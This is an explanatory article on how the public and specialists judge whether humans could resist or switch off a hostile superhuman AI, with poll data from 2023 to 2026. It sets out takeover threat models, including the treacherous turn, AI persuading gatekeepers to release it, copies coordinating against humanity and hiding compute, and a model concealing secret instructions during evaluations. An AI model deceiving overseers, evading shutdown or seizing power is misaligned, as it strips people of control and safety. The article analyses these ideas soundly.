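# What the public thinks about resisting a superhuman AI, and how people picture losing control

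## The question and the beliefs it combines

Since 2023, polling companies and research groups have repeatedly asked the public whether artificial intelligence might escape human control or even wipe out humanity. Part of that question is whether people could stop a machine more capable than any human if it turned against them. Specialists have long worried about this, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI for policymakers, traces the concern back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing. It is harder to find out what the public thinks, partly because few researchers have asked and partly because the usual poll questions combine this belief with others.

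At one end of the range of reactions, a respondent to an online survey, quoted in the blog post *My hobby*, wrote of a robot cleverer than humans, "You can't hide." At the other end, a lay respondent quoted in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, could not see why the computer running a supposedly dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". The second reaction is common enough to have standard rebuttals. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that today's systems run in corporate data centres whose owners are reluctant to shut down a source of revenue. Specialists sometimes share the instinct, and IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* disputes it.

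Both respondents assume, at least for the sake of argument, that a dangerous machine exists, but they disagree about what would happen next, which most poll questions don't cover.

### The terms

*Superhuman AI* means a system that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gave 2,000 US adults a slightly stronger description: systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Its examples included the kind of strategic planning a military campaign requires, at a level good enough to outmanoeuvre human organisations. Anyone who accepts that such a system will exist has already accepted part of the case that it would win a fight with humans.

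*Loss of control* is a state in which humans can no longer correct, direct or stop an AI system, whether it comes suddenly or gradually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it in nearly the same way, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If a system escapes its restraints and engineers easily shut it down the next day, the episode doesn't meet that definition, though many newspaper readers would call it losing control. So a person who thinks loss of control is unlikely may believe that AI will stay obedient, or that it will misbehave and people will regain control.

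The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight, from a passive kind, in which people come to lean on AI for so many decisions that their own control withers. The passive kind needs no hostile machine at all. (Passive is not the same as slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects loss of control to emerge gradually rather than all at once, and a system that works against its operators could also gain ground by degrees.)

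A *takeover* is a loss of control in which AI systems seize power against human opposition. *Resistance* is what humans do to stop or defeat a hostile AI system that already exists, including switching it off. *Prevention* is what humans do to keep such a system from being built or released. Unless qualified, *hopelessness* means the belief that resistance would fail.

### Three beliefs in one answer

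A person who expects a takeover to end in catastrophe holds three beliefs, and it helps to give each a letter:

- B: someone will build superhuman AI.
- H: once built, it will act against humans.
- F: resistance will then fail.

In probabilities, the three combine like this:

P(catastrophe) = P(B) × P(H given B) × P(F given B and H)

P(F given B and H) is the chance that resistance fails if the machine exists and has turned hostile. A person can put it at 100% and still be quite sure that no such machine will ever exist. Hopelessness refers only to a high value of this last term.

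Pollsters have asked about B by itself. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 67% expected superhuman AI to be developed and 23% expected something to prevent it. The survey for *My hobby* used a commercial pollster whose respondents answer online surveys for small rewards. They read a description of superhuman AI and were asked whether it would ever be possible. In mid-2025, 25% thought so, and 35% did in a rerun about half a year later. Belief in B seems to depend a good deal on how the question introduces it, which probably explains some of the gap between 35% and 67%. The Future of Life Institute's respondents read that several companies intended to build superhuman AI and that many researchers thought it could follow quickly once AI matched human experts, which gave them reasons to expect it. The samples also differed.

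The closest poll question to H comes from YouGov, which asked 2,082 British adults in December 2023 how an AI superintelligence would treat people if one existed. YouGov described it as more intellectually capable than the smartest humans. More respondents expected it to treat people poorly (42%) than well (15%). Treating people poorly is a weaker idea than attacking them, and YouGov didn't ask what people could do about it.

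Free-text answers can also mix the beliefs. Rethink Priorities asked Americans who disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority to explain why, and sorted their replies into themes. The theme "Control", found in 8.8% of replies, includes both a respondent who asked why nobody could shut the computer off, which is a doubt about F, and people who wrote that AI only does what its programmers tell it to do, which is a denial of H. Someone who denies H might still be as gloomy as the person who couldn't hide, if asked to imagine a machine that had turned hostile.

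Expert sceptics divide in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some who think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities and others who think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour and stop it. Both groups call catastrophe implausible, but only the second is confident that humans could stop a capable machine.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is a familiar device among people who estimate these risks. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six steps, all for the period up to 2070:

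1. Building AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it becomes possible and affordable: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than versions that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
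5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to above 10% in May 2022. The first two steps belong roughly to B and the next two to H. Step five, at 40%, is close to F. Carlsmith thought that even after a trillion dollars of damage, humans would more likely than not avoid permanent defeat, which readers couldn't infer from the 5% alone.

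Carlsmith also warned about the method. When people judge the later steps, they find it hard to suppose that the earlier ones have come true. Adding steps tends to lower the product, because few people like to give any single step a very high probability. The product is also a lower bound, because catastrophe might happen without one of the steps. With low and high guesses instead of the central ones, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

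The first of these warnings applies fairly strongly to lay respondents. A question about F requires people who think computers only follow instructions to imagine one that doesn't, and they may decline to. The formula is a way of sorting what people say, and it would be a mistake to assume they have three probabilities in mind.

### Why a headline figure cannot measure hopelessness

Take two imaginary respondents.

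| | P(B) | P(H given B) | P(F given B and H) | P(catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7.2% |
| Respondent 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 7.2% |

Respondent 1 doubts that the machine would turn on people, but thinks they would almost certainly lose if it did. Respondent 2 expects it to turn on people, but expects them to defeat it. Both would give a pollster the same *p(doom)* (a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or lasting disempowerment), although only Respondent 1 thinks resistance would be hopeless. A third respondent could reach 7.2% with 0.08, 0.9 and 1. This respondent is certain that resistance would fail, but isn't worried because they think the machine will probably never exist.

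The headline figure sets a minimum for P(F given B and H), because neither P(B) nor P(H given B) can be greater than 1. Someone who gives a 60% chance of catastrophe by this route must, to be consistent, put the chance that resistance fails at 60% or more. Someone who says 7.2% could put it anywhere from 7.2% to 100%. A low figure is therefore no evidence against hopelessness, though a headline like Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* is some evidence of it.

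The lower limit on F holds only if respondents had a hostile machine in mind. Many polls ask whether AI will cause extinction without saying how, and people may be thinking of what other people will do with it. Rethink Priorities quotes a respondent who thought governments using the technology on their own citizens were a much greater danger than any rogue AI. That kind of catastrophe doesn't involve resisting a machine, so expecting it sets no lower limit on F.

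*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) shows that a low estimate of extinction risk reveals little about the beliefs behind it. Public First polled 2,052 US adults in March 2023 and asked for the probability that advanced AI could cause human extinction within a hundred years. Around half of those who gave an opinion put it below 1 in 100, and 26% put it at 10% or more. (The summary gives 19% for the second group, possibly as a share of the whole sample.) The pollsters then asked the people who thought extinction highly unlikely for their reasons. Only 9% of them did not believe that anyone would develop advanced AI in the next hundred years, which means they reject B. Another reason, given by 53%, was that something else was more likely to destroy civilisation, which is compatible with any view about whether humans could defeat a hostile AI.

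Taking B, H and F from separate polls and multiplying them doesn't solve the problem either. If respondents 1 and 2 make up the whole sample, the averages for the three beliefs are 0.8, 0.35 and 0.525. Their product is 14.7%, about double what either person believes. Real polls are even less suitable because they mostly report the share of people who agree with a statement, not how probable each person thinks it is.

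### Resistance and prevention

Hopelessness about resistance is easy to confuse with hopelessness about prevention. In the formula, resistance affects F, while prevention affects B. Prevention also affects H when it means holding a system back until someone has shown that it is safe.

Comments from readers of the science site Live Science are a clear example of despair about prevention. The site asked whether AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. Of the 1,787 readers who had responded when it published *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, 46% wanted development to stop now and another 30% wanted to delay it until proper safeguards exist. Readers chose whether to take part, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Most of the commenters thought that things had already gone too far, and one wrote, "It is too late". That is a judgement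 about whether anyone can still halt the companies and governments building AI, and a person might hold it and still expect to be able to switch off a superhuman AI.

The reverse combination is just as coherent. Someone can be very pessimistic about F and, for that reason, strongly favor prevention. The online essay *Can't we just unplug it?* takes roughly this position, arguing that the most reliable course is to avoid building systems that nobody could unplug.

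Questions about policy record what people want. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that US voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 14%. Voters also said, by margins that held across party and age, that companies should build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down. A voter may support that condition because they trust an off switch to work, or because they fear it wouldn't and would rather the system not be built, so the result doesn't show whether voters think people could stay in control.

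Expectations about B are also an unclear measure of faith in prevention. The 23% in the Future of Life Institute survey who expected something to prevent superhuman AI include people who think the technology will fall short and people who think government will step in, and only the second group is hopeful about prevention. Among the 67% who expected it to be developed, some may expect strong safeguards to come with it and so not despair.

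The evidence comes from polls with closed questions (a fixed set of answers to choose from), free-text answers, interviews, press archives, research on fiction, and experiments. Very little of it addresses resistance directly. For example, Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll of 2,444 US adults covered topics from a pause on AI research to the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years, but not whether humans could defeat or switch off a hostile system. Most claims about how hopeless the public feels are therefore inferred from answers to other questions.

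## The argument that resistance would fail, and the case against it

Pollsters have rarely asked about F, the chance that resistance fails, but specialists have argued about it since at least 1951, when Alan Turing gave a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester titled *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*. He asked his listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible, and predicted that the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed their more recent machines for fear of that.

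In a BBC talk the same year, Turing also supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even then the species should feel greatly humbled. His tone was ironic, and scholars still disagree about how seriously he meant any of this. He didn't explain how the machines would win, though later writers have tried to.

### From ability to defeat

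Much of the modern argument comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, set out its premises formally. One of them carries most of the weight for F: an early superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to bring any resource on earth, humans included, under its control. That is a large thing to assume in one go, and it helps to break it up. Put together from Bostrom and the writers who followed him, the case goes roughly like this:

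1. Machine ability doesn't stop near the human level.
2. Enough ability of the right kinds brings power over the physical world, even to a system that starts without a body.
3. A hostile system would hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them.
4. It would gain a decisive lead before people, or other AI systems, could catch up.
5. From then on no countermeasure would work, including switching it off.

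The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, gives the fullest defence of the first premise in *The Problem* (2025). It points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. It also notes that connecting ten times as many chips is sometimes enough to give an AI ten times the computing power, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the size of human brains. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, took three days to go from knowing nothing about the game to being able to beat any human player.

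MIRI goes further and claims that once AI can do a task at all, it very soon does it vastly better than people. As a general rule this is wrong. Chess programs were playing complete games in the 1950s, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. This doesn't undermine the first premise, since the programs did eventually beat the champion, but the fourth is weaker if machines spend years at roughly human level while people study them and prepare.

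For the second premise, Bostrom lists six "superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises them as strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving one's own intelligence. A skill only counts as a superpower if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. By that definition, a machine with all six would win, so the question is whether a machine could get them. Bostrom thinks one skill could produce others. For example, a system that was very good at AI research could use that ability to give itself social skills.

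He also doubts that lacking a body would be much of an obstacle. Bostrom (2014) told an interviewer in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* that a superintelligence with no direct means of affecting the physical world might manipulate people into acting for it. An informal experiment from 2002 gives this a little support. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, set up a game in which a person playing an AI had two hours to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out of a box. According to The Spectator, at least two gatekeepers opened the box, although they knew the "AI" was dangerous and it had nothing of value to offer them. The gatekeepers were volunteers in a game with no real danger, so the result is weak evidence of how laboratory staff would behave, but it is still a problem for any plan that relies entirely on people refusing.

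The fourth premise is mostly about speed. MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, and calls this a minimum. In one week, they would do 10,000 weeks of thinking, or about 192 years, which MIRI rounds up to two hundred years of scientific progress. MIRI compares the resulting conflict to a 21st-century army fighting an 11th-century one.

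But two hundred years' worth of thinking would not necessarily produce two hundred years' worth of inventions. MIRI partly concedes this, noting that a car that is a hundred times faster won't get the groceries home a hundred times sooner, because of the traffic and the time in the store. It argues that very fast thinkers would run fewer tests, much as designers of space probes rely on planning and cheap simulations. How much testing they could avoid surely differs between fields, and nobody has measured it for the technologies that would decide a war.

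An AI could kill people without hating them. MIRI illustrates this by comparing people to crabgrass on a construction site, and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that humans would tend to die as a side effect of AIs using the world's resources for their own ends. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. That implies an F above 90% for this route, compared with Carlsmith's 40% for the most similar step.

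### Predicting the loss without predicting the moves

The usual answer to how a superhuman AI would defeat people is a comparison to chess. MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, author of a widely used AI textbook, who notes that a chess program on a laptop will beat any human and asks people to extend the idea from the chess board to the whole world. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to the summary on Kris Yotam's wiki, they argue that people would lose to a generally more capable AI just as they would lose to the chess program Stockfish, although nobody can say how the AI would win.

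The claim sounds like a dodge, but for chess it is simply true. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the weaker player's expected score (a win counts 1, a draw ½) depends only on *d*, the difference between the two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A player who is 400 points weaker can expect about 9% of the points, and one who is 800 points weaker about 1%. The formula gives these figures without using any information about openings or sacrifices. Anyone who could reliably predict Stockfish's moves could play them and be as strong as Stockfish. So if a person can't think of a way for a superhuman AI to win, that isn't much evidence that there is none. The book tells a story of how a disaster might happen, but Astral Codex Ten notes in its review that the book presents the story as just an example. Bostrom thinks fiction misleads people here, because a plot needs a machine that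 a small team can beat.

The chess comparison lacks the data that makes Elo ratings predictive. Those ratings summarise a huge number of games that people and programs have played. No such record exists for contests between humanity and a superhuman AI, so nobody knows the rating gap, or even whether one number could describe it. Chess also gives both sides the same pieces, whereas humans would start with all the armies, factories and power stations. Even in chess, the weaker player wins if the stronger one starts with too few pieces.

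MIRI argues that the weaker side is worse off in the real world than in chess, because the real world offers far more ways to attack. But it also offers more ways to defend, and it has luck, hidden information and long delays, which chess lacks and which can upset a good plan. It is hard to say which effect is larger. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is on the reading list about the book in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* Its title is a fair complaint, because refuting any particular scenario does not refute the argument.

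### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a machine much cleverer than people. He assumes that AI systems can do whatever a human working remotely from a computer can do, and that humans have, "for some weird reason", built them to work together to overthrow humanity. The second assumption amounts to granting H, which leaves only F.

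The argument depends on the fact that developing an AI system takes much more computation than running it. Once training is finished, the developer still has the computers, and can use them to run copies:

number of copies running for a year = computation used in training / computation one copy uses in a year

Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assuming that the system arrives around 2036, Karnofsky estimates that there would be several hundred million copies. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware, which could take their number into the billions.

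If each copy needs ten times as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, there would be a tenth as many, but a few tens of millions of tireless experts would still be a lot. The argument therefore depends much less on the exact number than on the copies acting together. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI and would balance each other. He thinks it fails if the AIs are willing to coordinate against humans, because what matters then is the total resources of AIs against those of humans. But his argument assumes that willingness. If some of the AIs stay loyal to humans or have conflicting aims, comparing the number of AIs with the number of humans is of very little use in predicting who would win.

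### Switching it off

The Rethink Priorities respondent who asked why nobody could just shut the computer off raised an objection that all these writers try to answer. A shutdown works only if people notice the danger in time, reach every place the system is running, accept the losses from doing without it, and agree to act.

Bostrom's best-known argument is that people might not notice the danger in time. In an excerpt from *Superintelligence* published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment and let it out because it behaves well. Bostrom calls what follows the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without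 warning once it is strong.

The AI needn't have been plotting from the start. Bostrom describes a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it can do that only by being helpful, but then it becomes capable enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Tests during the helpful years would have found no hidden plan, because the system had not formed one.

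Critics can reply that the first systems to attempt deception will probably be bad at it, and people will catch them and learn. MIRI agrees that early attempts will probably be inept. It cites a 2024 experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model given secret instructions in training hid them during evaluations, but reasoned incompetently about when to lie. But MIRI worries that clumsy attempts make observers complacent. Karnofsky also expects some warning signs, and compares the situation to a revolution, where people can quickly start fighting once they see a chance of success.

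Bostrom questions whether people could reach the system to shut it down by asking where the off switch to the entire Internet is. His argument is a little hasty, since a large AI system needs far more computing power than most machines on the Internet can offer. Karnofsky concedes that if everyone could see that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are, and drastically reduce the AIs' numbers. Hostile AIs would therefore need somewhere safe to run first, which he thinks they could get through human allies or by disguising what they were doing on a company's own machines. So his argument about reaching the system depends on the earlier one about whether people would notice.

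Dependence on AI makes the third step harder. MIRI expects AI to become so entangled with the economy that shutting down advanced services gets steadily more costly, and thinks time may be running out to keep critical infrastructure independent of it. Yet governments do sometimes accept enormous costs in an emergency, as they did when they closed much of the economy in 2020. The danger then was visible, so a similar response to AI would again depend on noticing the danger.

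MIRI argues that a cautious company can stop if it finds its own system dangerous, but that this would not stop less cautious competitors, and that clear evidence of danger may not produce the political will for an international halt. It proposes an off switch, for which governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and settle in advance who can order a shutdown. This is a form of prevention, because the switch has to stop development before superintelligence exists. Bostrom is roughly as pessimistic as MIRI about resisting a superintelligence, but in 2014 he saw no prospect of people stopping AI development, while MIRI thinks prevention could still work.

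IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom* reports a talk in which Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees hadn't flicked the off switch to humanity, since they certainly had reasons. In the 2014 interview he wondered whether the other great apes would do much better if every human had a little off switch at the back of the neck. The comparison assumes that the gap in ability between AI and humans would be as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees. It also leaves out that chimpanzees didn't build humans or have a chance to test them first.

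Another disagreement is about what happens after an AI's attempt fails. MIRI says a superintelligence could try many approaches at once and only one would need to work. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If instead the attempts come one after another, and the first failure leads people to shut the system down for good, the chance stays at 5%. Much of the dispute about F is over which of these cases is closer to the truth.

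### The case that people could win

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the second premise, that intelligence brings power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular power over other animals. Davis answered that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked whether the right comparison might instead be an elephant and a mouse.

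Humans with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years without much control over nature, and their power grew as they accumulated knowledge and tools. This history gives Davis some support, but it is limited because an AI trained on human writing starts with a good deal of that knowledge, though it still has to acquire the tools.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop a related objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and point out that technology has vastly increased human power while human biology stayed the same. They therefore compare an AI with people who have AI tools, rather than with unaided humans. They also expect AI to spread slowly through high-stakes work, because organisations want proof of reliability before handing over important decisions. In the meantime, people can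 use familiar safeguards such as audits, monitoring, limits on access and fail-safes.

Anyone who believes in the treacherous turn will object that a deceptive system would also build up a record of reliability. Organisations may also be less careful than Narayanan and Kapoor claim. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok, built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update; its owner briefly took it down, then restored it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their claim was about high-stakes uses, such as running a power grid, rather than chatbots. Still, the episode suggests that commercial pressure can override caution in at least some cases.

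In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule it out, but thought it would be immensely difficult because people are numerous, widely dispersed and good at adapting. An AI would need to aim for extinction, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and be able to keep running without human maintenance.

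The last requirement seems the hardest for the pessimists to explain, since today's computers depend on people to run power stations and make replacement parts. An AI that killed those people too early would eventually stop working. But an AI could take over without causing extinction. If it kept a workforce alive under its control, it would fail RAND's test and still have defeated humanity. MIRI would add that a superintelligence could invent methods that nobody has thought to analyse.

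A critic of Bostrom in Quillette (2024) suggests another way humans could lose without going extinct: a curious superintelligence might keep a populated Earth as an "organism lab" while it mined the rest of the solar system. This argument is about what the AI would do after winning, and it concedes that resistance would fail.

Another criticism, made by Internet of Bugs in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, is that Yudkowsky and Soares describe superintelligence in two different ways, as better than every human at almost every mental task and as smarter than humanity collectively. Beating every chess player one at a time doesn't show that a program could outdo the millions of specialists who jointly run a civilisation. This objection doesn't apply to Karnofsky's version, because hundreds of millions of copies would be a collective too.

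The chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this step is titled "We'd Lose". According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter answers the objections that an AI is stuck inside a computer and that a decisive technological lead would take a long time to develop. Lawfare's review of the book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as one of three questions that remain open.

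The critics' best point may be that defenders would have AI too. If capable systems arrive gradually, people could use slightly older, better-understood ones to watch the newest and to repair weaknesses before a hostile system finds them. MIRI thinks it is unsound to use unaligned AI for work as complex as making other AI safe, and Karnofsky fears that the defending systems would join the hostile one. These objections have some force if all advanced AI shares the same defect, but much less if developers can make even moderately capable systems dependable.

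### Losing without a battle

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues give a theory of the passive loss of control described earlier. Unlike the arguments so far, theirs does not assume a hostile machine. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even people without a vote can therefore withhold their work, spending, taxes or military service.

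If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, people lose that leverage. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't. A government that draws its revenue from AI-run industry depends less on its citizens' work and consent, much as some oil-rich states do now. These effects reinforce each other, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the state, which then has less reason to protect the people they replaced. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, but eventually people may be unable to change course or, in the worst case, to secure what they need to live.

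This route skips H in the formula. The off switch may work throughout, but everyone who could press it has a strong reason not to.

Against this argument, people whose AI systems do follow instructions could ask those systems to warn them and defend their interests, and voters could pass laws that keep humans in important roles while they still have the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would put companies and states that showed such restraint at a disadvantage, so the disagreement is mostly about whether people can coordinate. Bostrom doubted in 2014 that humanity had ever controlled its destiny. He compared it to a school bus full of quarrelling children, speeding down a mountain road with nobody driving.

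### Where the two sides part

Pollsters have asked the public about a few of these premises, one at a time. A layperson who says that resistance is hopeless, or that someone would shut the AI down, may be relying on any of them.

| Premise | Those who expect defeat | Their critics |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lead | AI will far surpass people, including people working together | People equipped with AI tools will stay close enough to compete |
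| 2. Power | Superior intelligence, or sheer numbers, will bring control of the physical world | Power also takes tools, resources and time, and institutions can withhold them |
| 3. Warning | A hostile system will hide until it can win | Early attempts will be clumsy, and people will catch them |
| 4. Speed | The decisive lead will come too fast for a response | Experiments, construction and adoption will slow it down |
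| 5. Sides | AI systems will act together, or the defenders' AI will be unreliable | Some AI systems will remain useful against a hostile one |
| 6. Reach | The system will secure somewhere to run that people can't shut down | It will depend on large sites and human maintenance |
| 7. Will | Dependence and rivalry will keep people from acting | People will accept the cost once the danger is plain |
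| 8. Battle | People can lose control without any attack | People can keep their leverage through law and politics |

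## Opinion polls on AI escaping control or destroying humanity

Pollsters usually ask whether AI will destroy humanity and skip most of what would have to happen first. Several of them asked in September 2026, when the subject was getting a lot of attention. A researcher had just quit the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the leading US companies to slow down together. Many respondents had probably heard some of this.

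### The polls of autumn 2026

Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 26% of Harris voters saw a significant risk, compared with 17% of Trump voters.

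The two reports paraphrase that most alarming answer differently. According to The Blaze, these people think AI *will* almost certainly destroy humanity, while Landymore writes that they are almost certain it *could*. The second claim is much weaker, since someone can believe that nuclear weapons could destroy humanity without expecting them to. So it would be rash to describe 17% of Americans as sure that AI will destroy humanity.

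CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to harm others. YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults for the poll between 16 and 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Harm can be far less serious than the destruction of humanity, and a respondent who was thinking of a driverless car hitting a pedestrian could honestly say they were worried.

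Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked respondents whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and AI agents for 33%, while another 2% volunteered that neither would happen. This is one of the more useful results on resistance because it shows that about half the public worries more about other people than about autonomous AI, though they may still take the threat from AI seriously.

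In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", the highest figure of the season. Because the wording is "could potentially threaten", a person can share this concern and still think extinction very improbable.

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. Its respondents came from Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, which recruits from a random sample of addresses rather than letting anyone sign up. The poll found that 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans.

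### Why the figures range from 16% to 73%

Results also varied in polls from the preceding year. In October 2025, 53% of Americans in a Yahoo/YouGov poll thought AI was likely to destroy humanity someday. In a spring survey that YouGov ran for its own use, 45% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race (YouGov, 2026). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely. When YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 16% included robots or AI.

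| Poll | Dates | Sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 US citizens, online opt-in panel | Which causes of extinction are most likely (up to three) | 16% chose robots or AI |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | US adults | Whether AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US citizens, online opt-in panel | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very, 27% somewhat concerned |
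| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether human extinction from AI is likely | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 37% significant or higher, 63% moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
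| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | US adults, randomly recruited panel | Whether the risk of extinction is high | 33% high |

The same person could seem worried in some of these polls and unworried in others without changing her mind. Suppose she thinks AI has a 15% chance of wiping out humanity. She might well call that a moderate risk in Politico's poll and say she was concerned in Quinnipiac's. But she would have to call extinction unlikely in Jain's poll for the magazine *The Argument*. She would also leave AI off YouGov's list if she thought nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic were each more probable.

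Comparing Yahoo's 53% with Politico's 63% therefore doesn't show whether fear of AI rose in the eleven months between the polls. Yahoo's figure counts people who called destruction likely, while Politico's includes everyone who saw a moderate risk, which is a much lower bar. Counting only those who saw a significant risk or worse would reduce Politico's figure to 37%, and the same comparison would then show fear falling by sixteen points instead of rising by ten.

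Answers to the questions that require a strong judgement are fairly similar: 27% (extinction is likely), 33% (the risk is high) and 37% (the risk is at least significant). Yahoo's 53% is much higher, and it isn't clear why twice as many people chose "likely" there as in Jain's poll. Registered voters differ a little from adults in general, but hardly by that much. "Someday" also covers a very long period.

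Questions about concern are also ambiguous, because concern depends on both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may be very concerned, because everyone would die. Someone else may take "concerned" to mean expecting it to happen, and say no.

Comparing two YouGov questions gives a rough check on how closely these answers follow people's beliefs. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of people surveyed in March 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that *a technology* would end the human race. Because AI is a technology, at least as many people should be concerned about technology in general as about AI. But slightly fewer were (41% against 45%), and fewer were very concerned (14% against 18%). The differences are small enough to be sampling error. If they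 are real, one possible explanation is that naming AI brings a particular disaster to mind, while "a technology" leaves people to think of their own.

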